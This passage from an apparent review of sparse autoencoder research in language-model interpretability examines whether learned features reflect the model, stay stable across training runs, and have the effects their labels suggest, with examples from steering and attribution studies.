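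This is like the improvement from A to B in the invented example, with better coverage and no measured loss of interpretability. It also suggests that standard SAEs use some of their features for patterns that have little effect on the model's output. The evidence comes from GPT-2 small and an even smaller model trained on children's stories, with about 200 features scored per SAE. Braun and colleagues did not test for absorption. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

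Later work reduced the compute the method needs. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in the standard way and added the comparison of outputs only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in loss by 20–50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead keeps the SAE fixed and adjusts the language model to suit it, but, as Karvonen notes, researchers are then no longer studying the original model.

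Combining these methods brought little further benefit, so Karvonen concluded that they all correct the same simple error in standard SAEs. The effects on interpretability were less clear than in Braun and colleagues' experiments. For ReLU SAEs, fine-tuning improved the RAVEL scores and made it easier to find single features that matched known concepts, but it lowered the scores on a test that ablates features to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Even after fine-tuning, at least half of the increase in loss remained.

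## Whether learned features reflect the model or the training procedure

The features in a dictionary with excellent coverage could still reflect the text or the SAE's training more than the language model. Researchers test for this by replacing the language model with one with random weights, holding part of the SAE at random values, or retraining the SAE with a different seed, size or sample of text.

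The first kind of test has a precedent in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted emotional situations, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism.

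### Random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

- one with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of the trained weights;
- one that kept only the trained vectors for turning tokens into numbers and back;
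- the model as it was before any training.

In the control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

They scored 100 features per SAE with fuzzing, in which a judge model is given a feature's label and a text with some tokens marked, and predicts whether the feature was active on those tokens. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions differed more in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

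A random model can produce clear features because text already has a sparse structure, and random weights preserve much of it. Suppose we multiply the three colour vectors from earlier by a random matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). Red becomes (2, 0), green (−0.13, 0.87) and blue (−1.87, −0.87). Red with faint green becomes (1.97, 0.17), which is the same mixture of the new vectors, so an SAE can still be used to look for three colours. A random transformer also gives the token "lion" the same starting vector each time it appears, and a feature that detects this vector gets an excellent score even though the model has learned nothing about lions.

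Random layers may also add sparse structure. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured random vectors through a small random MLP, SAEs could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the inputs had sparse structure. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

The features did differ in a way that the scores did not show. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models. The "lion" feature may even be faithful to the random model, since that model mostly passes on the identity of tokens.

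### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and restricts what the SAE can learn. It compares ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions stay at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
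- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each feature activates stay random, and training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from observing one SAE during ordinary training. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance in the activations, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had hardly moved.

These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, and causal editing is the RAVEL test described earlier.

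| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on both of these tests and on interpretability (the 0.87 against 0.90 mentioned earlier). But the probing score it cites comes from the frozen decoder and the causal editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline did well on everything. In an appendix with 30 comparisons across layers, models and SAE types, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. The tests do detect what SAEs learn, although the difference is often only a few points.

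The baselines are also less random than their names suggest. A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that value, so it can still learn a lot. This freedom does not fully explain the baselines' performance, because when the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which lowers that 0.6 to about 0.3, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. More importantly, both decoder baselines have a trainable encoder, and the encoder alone determines when features activate, so their high interpretability scores are not very surprising. The frozen encoder is the harder test of interpretability, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

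Dictionary size probably accounts for some of the baselines' success. These SAEs had 73,728 features, and the probing test picks the one that best separates examples of a concept from other text. With so many to choose from, some will do fairly well by chance.

The same paper tests SAEs on synthetic data, where the true directions are known. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and generated each activation from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features and the correct average sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

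When all directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. A Top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. The Top-k SAE recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

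An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features. The recovery rates may not carry over to language models, because twenty random directions in 100 dimensions interfere with one another a great deal and the advantage of Top-k SAEs disappeared on real activations. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

### Retraining with another seed

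SAEs and transcoders start training from random weights. If their features reflect the language model, the choice of starting weights should make little difference.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same text in the same order, with different starting weights. They matched the features in each pair one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. SAEs with about 32,000 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

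Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. The feature it was paired with in another SAE was active on characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that other SAE might never have found the country-name feature.

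Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features recur. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature of one SAE in the other 95, using only decoder directions and the same threshold of 0.7. They called a feature stable if it appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it appeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended heavily on the type of SAE:

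| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The researchers compared the effects of removing stable and unstable features. They removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often, but removing the stable ones still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Unstable features also tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

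Stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which auto-interpretability scores could not do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels for the random model's features could still score well.

Unstable features were not simply noise. Any one of them rarely recurred, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every SAE, with fewer dimensions than the region that stable features occupied. The colour example shows how this could happen. Instead of red, green and blue, a second SAE could learn yellow (red plus green), cyan (green plus blue) and magenta (blue plus red):

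- yellow = (1/2, √3/2)
- cyan = (−1, 0)
- magenta = (1/2, −√3/2)

Either set can represent every point in the plane with at most two active features. But each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest neighbours in the old set, so none of the features match. The first SAE represents the activation (1, 0) as red, and the second represents it as yellow and magenta.

To test whether this mechanism could produce instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 80 directions spread over 32 dimensions and 20 directions confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

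### More data

A natural hope is that features disagree because the SAEs have not seen enough text. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens' worth of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. They used the same strict criterion as Paulo and Belrose. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that matched the reference was:

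| SAE | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

More data helped, but most features still had no strict match at 50 million tokens, when the reconstructions were about as good as the reference's. Scores on other common tests, including auto-interpretability, did not improve consistently with more data and were sometimes better with smaller samples. These tests are therefore a poor way to tell whether an SAE's features would change with further training.

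The experiment does not show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens would agree. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 on up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Larger dictionaries

An SAE with a larger dictionary should find some things that a smaller one misses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning a set that is unique and complete and whose features cannot be broken down further.

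Researchers moved features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so adding the feature duplicated it. The smaller SAEs were incomplete. For GPT-2 small, for example, an SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for "make sure" with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768.

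Leask and colleagues then trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features, to see whether these directions were sums of simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. The parts resembled features that smaller SAEs had learned directly. They concluded that larger SAEs combine simpler features into compounds, like the "blue square" feature described earlier, and that researchers should choose an SAE size to suit their task.

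The first result is stronger than the second. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so much of each direction was not a sum of the simpler parts. Splitting a direction into parts also does not show which parts the model uses, because a language model could have a variable for Einstein whose direction happens to overlap with the one for scientists.

### A theory of atomic features

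Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a more hopeful account. They assume that a model's representation of a text x is a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

where each aᵢ is the direction of one "atomic" feature and at most K of the M features are active on any text. If the directions are distinct enough and every combination of K features occurs at sufficiently varied strengths, they prove that there is no equally efficient alternative. Any other dictionary that describes the representations exactly with fewer features must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

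They give the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is useful until the person sees a tree alone and has to call it something like "sidewalktree without sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better once each appears alone.

A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atomic feature. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all features outside the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m recovers every feature for which

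pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, however. If the i-th most common feature has a probability proportional to 1/i², then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) features. With C = 1, that would be 64 features in a dictionary of 4,096. Simulated SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises.

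Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while the figure for principal components was mostly zero and never above 15%.

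The theory also predicts that general features which disappear as a dictionary grows should come back when it grows further. The table shows how often the feature for the initial letter "a" was active on inputs with four different beginnings:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

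In the middle-sized SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the general feature. The largest SAE had both the general and specific features.

This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues, who found more absorption in wider SAEs. The number of active features may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues raised that number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew, and the dip in the "a" feature disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest ones. In the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied, the dictionary grew 128-fold while the average number of active features rose only from 35 to 44. Pressure to use few features at once favours compounds like "Einstein", so those results may be due more to an overly strict sparsity setting than to a general property of large SAEs.

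The theory could also be consistent with the disagreement between seeds. The persistent features from an SAE with 4,096 features make up only about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072, so the common features could be stable while most of the rest vary. Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist, but they have not yet tested the theory on the residual streams of language models. Their experiments used embeddings, which are a model's final output, so they cannot show whether later layers use the features.

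### Why identifiability matters

A quantity is identifiable if the available evidence is compatible with only one value of it. Machine learning researchers faced the problem of non-identifiability before SAEs became popular, when they tried to recover the separate factors behind a dataset, such as the shape and colour of objects in images, without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that such recovery is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data.

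Suppose a dataset depends on two independent factors, a and b, that follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. The combinations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are also independent and follow that distribution. Either pair could have produced the same data, so collecting more would not show which one did. In their experiments, Locatello and colleagues could not pick out the models that had separated the factors well unless they used labels. An extended version of their paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement did not always agree with one another.

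SAEs avoid this particular impossibility by assuming sparsity. If a and b are usually zero, most data points involve only one of them, while the rotated pair would need two non-zero values, so sparsity favours a and b. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues relies on an assumption of this kind. Ghosh and colleagues, who need a similar assumption, prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will converge to the same features as one trained on all of it, provided the best possible SAEs all have the same features and training comes close to finding them. Without those conditions, more data could just give a more precise estimate of how well several different dictionaries fit.

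The assumption also has to be true of the language model. The drawing model described earlier does not meet the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, because its three numbers were usually all active at once and occurred in only three combinations. This means the sparsest dictionary did not have to match the model's own variables.

A faithful explanation should not depend on an arbitrary choice of SAE. Suppose one SAE gives the explanation "the model answered 'rose' because the red feature was active", and another gives "because the yellow and magenta features were active". If both fit the evidence equally well, we have no grounds for saying that the model uses red and not the other two. We could still make the weaker claim that the cause lies somewhere in the plane that both sets of features describe, which would hold even if the SAE were retrained.

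### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data, with a margin of error. It separates four problems that often go under the single heading of fragility:

- **Estimation error:** the explanation changes with the seed or the sample of text.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly. The error that SAEs leave behind however large they become may be an example.
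- **Non-identifiability:** incompatible explanations fit equally well, as with the two sets of colours.
- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** a researcher cites an interpretability score as evidence of learned computation, although a "lion" feature in a random model would score just as well.

Averaging over more runs helps with the first problem but not with the others. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured error. If several explanations remain, researchers should report all of them. They should also compare their results with those from random or partly random models. For instance, if training made no difference to the score, the probability that a trained model would score higher than 20 random versions of itself is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

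One objection is that better methods will solve these problems without a statistical framework. The paper replies that many improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, not test them.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. This method filters out features that arise by chance in a single training run, but not those caused by a bias that every run shares. The "giraffe" feature would probably recur with every seed, because the sparsity penalty favours it each time.

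## Whether a feature has the effect its label suggests

A feature that reappears in every training run can still mislead people if its label is wrong about its effects. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* gives an example from Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. One SAE feature distinguished known from unknown entities, and given one of each, its activation would rank them correctly about 81% of the time. But steering this feature alone had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. This result doesn't support the explanation someone might draw from the feature, that the model refused because a name was unfamiliar.

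### Input and output descriptions

An input description of a feature covers the texts that activate it, and an output description covers what the feature changes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of Gemma-2 models in both ways. They first listed the 20 tokens that each feature promotes most directly, by applying the model's last step, which turns a vector into logits, to the feature's decoder direction.

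- **Input score:** the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on the list.
- **Output score:** the rise in the probability of the best-ranked token on the list when the feature is greatly amplified on the prompt "In my experience,", with a small adjustment for the token's rank.

Two of their features show how far apart these scores can be:

| Feature | Top tokens on its list | Input score | Output score | Effect of steering |
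|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | Forms of "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | Little at first, then "school school school" |
| Layer 22 | Forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | A fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair |

The input description of the layer 8 feature is "the word 'primary'", but its output description is closer to "words that follow 'primary'". Neither is wrong. If later layers use the feature as a signal that the current word is "primary", then "school" is a sensible continuation. An explanation of why the model wrote "school" could faithfully cite this feature, but anyone who expected the feature to make the model write "primary" would be mistaken. Similarly, a feature for "contact" in layer 18 made the model write about "lenses".

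Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few features scored highly on both. Features in the middle layers scored poorly on both, but they may still affect the output. The output score counts only the tokens a feature promotes directly, so a feature that works by activating other features can score low.

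### Choosing features by their effects

Arad and colleagues recommend using output scores to choose features for steering. They counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in steered texts of up to 20 tokens. The average was 0.5–0.6 for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with output scores above 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random did not change the average. This test is somewhat circular, because the output score and the count use the same list.

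AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It pairs features with written concepts, and a language model rates each steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that fails completely on any of them gets 0. The results for Gemma-2-9B were:

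| Layer | Earlier published SAE score | All features, new run | Output score of at least 0.1 | Prompting the model instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement over the earlier published scores. Compared with the paper's own run on all features, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. These smaller gains still suggest that SAEs have performed poorly at steering partly because researchers chose features by their activations.

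If labels are a good guide to effects, SAEs with more interpretable features should also be better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and found a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.298 between auto-interpretability scores and AxBench steering scores. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, but close to zero or negative among those with over 500 active features. It also disappeared when the researchers selected features that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token.

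These correlations compare whole SAEs, so they don't measure how often individual labels are wrong. A feature could also have the effect its label suggests but get a low steering score because amplifying it made the text less fluent.

In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched SAEs for features that matched given concepts. Several agents found features that separated texts with and without the concept almost perfectly, but very few of these features were reliable for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activations best predict a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it, and suggests adding related features that the SAE has split off from them. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) tested features in multiple-choice question answering at three steering strengths. The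 effect increased with each step in strength for 51.8% of the selected pairs of features and questions, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

Other results are more favourable. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baseline methods at steering. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images in ways that should make a car stop, and recorded which SAE features in the driving model responded. Separately, it amplified each of these features and measured the change in braking. Features that responded to the edits also tended to change braking in the expected direction. This is good evidence because the two measurements of each feature are independent. However, braking can only increase or decrease, while a feature in a language model can change the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens, so its label can be wrong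 in many more ways.

### An audit with known concepts

In a real model, a steering test could fail because the label, the feature or the test itself is bad. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) avoided this problem by using a small network that compresses 32 artificial concepts into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 of the concepts well and dropped the rest.

Bal trained two Top-k SAEs on its activations, a good one with 4 active features and a deliberately degraded one with 13. For each of the 22 concepts, he found the feature whose decoder direction was most closely aligned with the concept's direction. He then gave the network inputs containing only that concept, ablated the matching feature, and calculated

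ablation specificity = (drop in the concept's output) / (average change in the other outputs)

If the concept's output falls by 0.5 and the others change by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A specificity near 1 would mean the ablation changed the concept's output about as much as it changed the others.

The median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and 0 for the degraded one. Across both SAEs, the logarithm of specificity correlated with the cosine similarity between the feature and the concept at 0.657. Closely aligned features tended to have more precise effects, but alignment accounted for only about 43% of the variation in log specificity (0.657²).

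Part of the reason is that alignment concerns only the decoder, while the encoder determines when a feature is active. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features were never active when their concept was present, so ablating them changed nothing. One of the 17 had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with its concept, above the usual threshold of 0.90 for counting a concept as recovered. The 17 are 77% of all 22 matches, although Bal's summary describes them as up to 77% of the features that pass this threshold. Only about 11% of the concepts passed it in this SAE, so most of the inactive features were poor matches.

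Bal later repeated the experiment with settings that made the training reproducible:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Median specificity, first run | 168.8 | 0 |
| Median specificity, second run | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Correlation between alignment and log specificity, second run | 0.859 | 0.471 |
| Matches above 0.90 that were never active, second run | 2 of 22 | 3 of 18 |

The median of 0 was therefore not stable, but the good SAE did better both times. The correlations, which cover only features that were active for their concept, suggest that alignment predicts effects less well when the SAE is worse, which is when a researcher most needs a warning.

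All five inactive matches in the second run involved pairs of concepts with opposite directions. Suppose concept A has the direction (1, 0), concept B has (−1, 0), and a feature's activation is the ReLU of the first coordinate. The activation is then 1 for A and 0 for B. The feature's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of −1 with B, which Bal counted as a perfect match because his measure ignored the sign. Ablating the feature has no effect on B, but subtracting its direction from the activations produces B. In the good SAE, steering this way changed the right concept 203 and 310 times as much as the others.

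These cases are less alarming than a cosine of nearly 1 suggests, because a measure that took account of the sign would not have counted them as matches. They also affect some labels more than others. A researcher who labelled the feature "A" from its activations would be right about when it is active, but would not know that it can also be used to produce B. If the researcher instead compared directions and ignored the sign, they might label it "B" and use it to detect B, even though it never activates on B.

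Bal also applied the method to a published SAE for GPT-2 small, estimating the directions of 83 concepts from averages over example sentences. Only seven concepts had a feature whose cosine similarity to the estimated direction was at least 0.5, and one of those features was never active for its concept. The median specificity of the seven features was 1.63, so most of them affected their own concept little more than they affected other concepts. Seven features from one layer are too few to estimate a general rate, and the estimated directions may not be the ones the model uses.

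### Comparisons with supervised features

We can also ask how SAE features compare with features that researchers build from labelled examples. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model's circuit is well studied. They described each sentence by its indirect object, its repeated name, and which of the two names comes first. The supervised feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is

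(average activation over sentences whose indirect object is Mary) − (average over all sentences)

To change John to Mary in an activation, researchers subtract the John feature and add the Mary feature. For example, if the overall average is (2, 2), the Mary average is (3, 2) and the John average is (2, 4), subtracting the overall average from each name's average gives a Mary feature of (1, 0) and a John feature of (0, 2). An activation of (2.1, 4.2) then becomes (3.1, 2.2).

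They compared these features with SAEs in three ways:

- **Approximation:** can the model still do the task when reconstructions replace its activations, and does it fail when they are removed?
- **Control:** does swapping one or two features give the same prediction as copying in the activation from a sentence with the desired name?
- **Interpretation:** do features match the task's attributes, and does choosing features by those matches still give control?

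They measured interpretation with the F1 score, which combines the share of a feature's activations that fit its label with the share of sentences fitting the label that activate the feature. Suppose the label is "Mary is the indirect object" and the feature is active on 100 sentences. If the label fits 80 of those sentences, and 90 sentences in the whole dataset, the two shares are 80% and 89%, and the F1 score is 0.84.

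Standard ReLU SAEs trained on the task's own sentences approximated the activations well but gave poor control. SAEs trained on general web text did worse on both. Gated and especially Top-k SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised features at control. Freezing an SAE's decoder at random directions made control much worse. These results are some of the best evidence that SAE features can have precise effects.

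However, the SAEs were most competitive when an algorithm could choose whichever active features moved the activation closest to the target. They did less well when it had to choose features by F1 score, as someone relying on labels would. The features could often produce the intended change, but their labels were not always the best way to find them. The setting was unusually favourable, because all the sentences followed a few templates and the Top-k SAEs had three active features for a task with three attributes.

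RAVEL, the test of changing one fact about an entity while preserving others, uses more varied knowledge. A researcher gives the model "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and replaces the values of selected features with their values from the same sentence about Tokyo. The model should now answer "Japan" but still give the right language for Paris. An explanation can pass this test without being short. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the standard procedure for finding the features that control a city's country in Gemma-2-2B. It selected 2,828 features from a Top-k SAE and 12,900 from a ReLU SAE, where each SAE had about 65,000 features in total. The test covers many countries, so one feature could not have been enough, but these numbers are still far from one feature per concept.

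RAVEL, AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) all compare ways of finding and changing known concepts. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025), such studies suggest that SAEs are generally worse at this than simple methods that use labelled examples. One such method is a linear probe, which learns to predict a concept from activations. Another takes the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. Researchers who already know which concept they want therefore usually have little reason to look for it with an SAE. The benchmarks do not test the main attraction of SAEs, their ability to reveal concepts nobody had thought of.

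### Side effects and changes with context

A feature that reliably affects the concept in its label may also affect other concepts. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B on them. By standard measures, most features responded to only one of these concepts, although each concept was spread over at least ten features.

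They then steered with the feature that seemed to have the most influence on each concept and measured its selectivity, which is the change in that concept divided by the total change in the others. If a feature changes its own concept by 1 and each of eight other concepts by 0.5, its selectivity is 1 / 4 = 0.25. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, SAE type and training data. Steering promoted the intended concept but also substantially affected unrelated ones.

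These side effects were at least predictable, in that the effect of steering two features together was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) found that statistics collected before any steering, such as how features' directions relate and which features are active together, partly predict how stable a feature's effect is and how many other features it disturbs. Mueller and colleagues used only four concepts and held each feature at five times its highest observed activation, so features may be more selective at ordinary strengths. Still, their results show that a feature that responds to only one concept can influence others.

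Hoang and colleagues examined whether a feature has the same effect in different contexts. For each text on which a feature was active, they ran Gemma-2-2B with and without the feature in the SAE's reconstruction and recorded the change in every token's logit. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the changes for each pair of texts and took the average. A feature for Paris that always promotes "France" would score close to 1. If a feature promotes one word in two texts and an unrelated word in a third, the three pairs have similarities of 1, 0 and 0, so the score is 0.33.

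High scores were rare, but some of this variation is expected if the label is correct. In one task, the prompt contains a sequence of random words, such as "georgia all berry enlarged", and later repeats "georgia all berry". The model should then write "enlarged". A feature that helps with copying should promote a different word each time, because the word to be copied changes. Hoang and colleagues call such features pointer-like.

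These features could have large effects. In a similar task, prompts assigned an arbitrary label to each set of trigger words. Nine features in a Top-k SAE were active on nearly all the examples, and ablating them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Ablating nine other features with similar activity reduced it only to 94% on average. A label such as "applies a rule from the prompt" might therefore be faithful even though no single word describes the features' effects.

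The results for features that carry fixed facts, such as which country a city is in, are harder to reconcile with the third premise. We would expect these features to have the same effect whenever they are active. Their effects had more structure than those of pointer-like features, but usually varied along several directions. A feature's decoder direction is fixed, but its influence passes through later attention and MLP layers, which also respond to the rest of the text. A label that correctly describes a feature's effect in one context may therefore need testing in others.

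### Attribution scores

Ablating thousands of features one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate their effects with attribution methods, which divide a prediction among its inputs. SHAP is a popular one based on Shapley values from game theory. It averages the difference a feature makes when added to different combinations of the others. For a linear probe, this reduces to

contribution = weight × (activation − average activation)

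so a feature with a weight of 2, an activation of 3 and an average activation of 1 contributes 4. Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, give the same answer for a linear probe but can differ for a nonlinear one.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested all three attribution methods on movie reviews, using SAE features from GPT-2 small. They trained probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features, and used the methods to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. They then steered each feature in GPT-2 itself and measured how much the logit difference ("wonderful" minus "awful") changed.

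For a small nonlinear probe, the methods' rankings of the 116 features correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. Their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant, so the attributions did not help predict whether a feature would favour "wonderful" or "awful".

This result shows that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that they have found the causes of an output. The result is weaker evidence against the methods, because the attributions explained the probe while the interventions changed GPT-2. All three methods could agree because they describe the probe perfectly, even if GPT-2 used different features. The measure of sentiment, the difference between the two logits, was also noisy. Deleting the one sentiment word in a sentence moved it in the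 expected direction only 77% of the time.

In those edited sentences, SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activations had changed when the researchers added a clause that expressed a sentiment (AUROC 0.79, where 0.5 is chance), but it was close to chance when they deleted a sentiment word (0.52). They suggest that a deletion changes many features by small amounts, which would make its effect hard to explain with only a few features.

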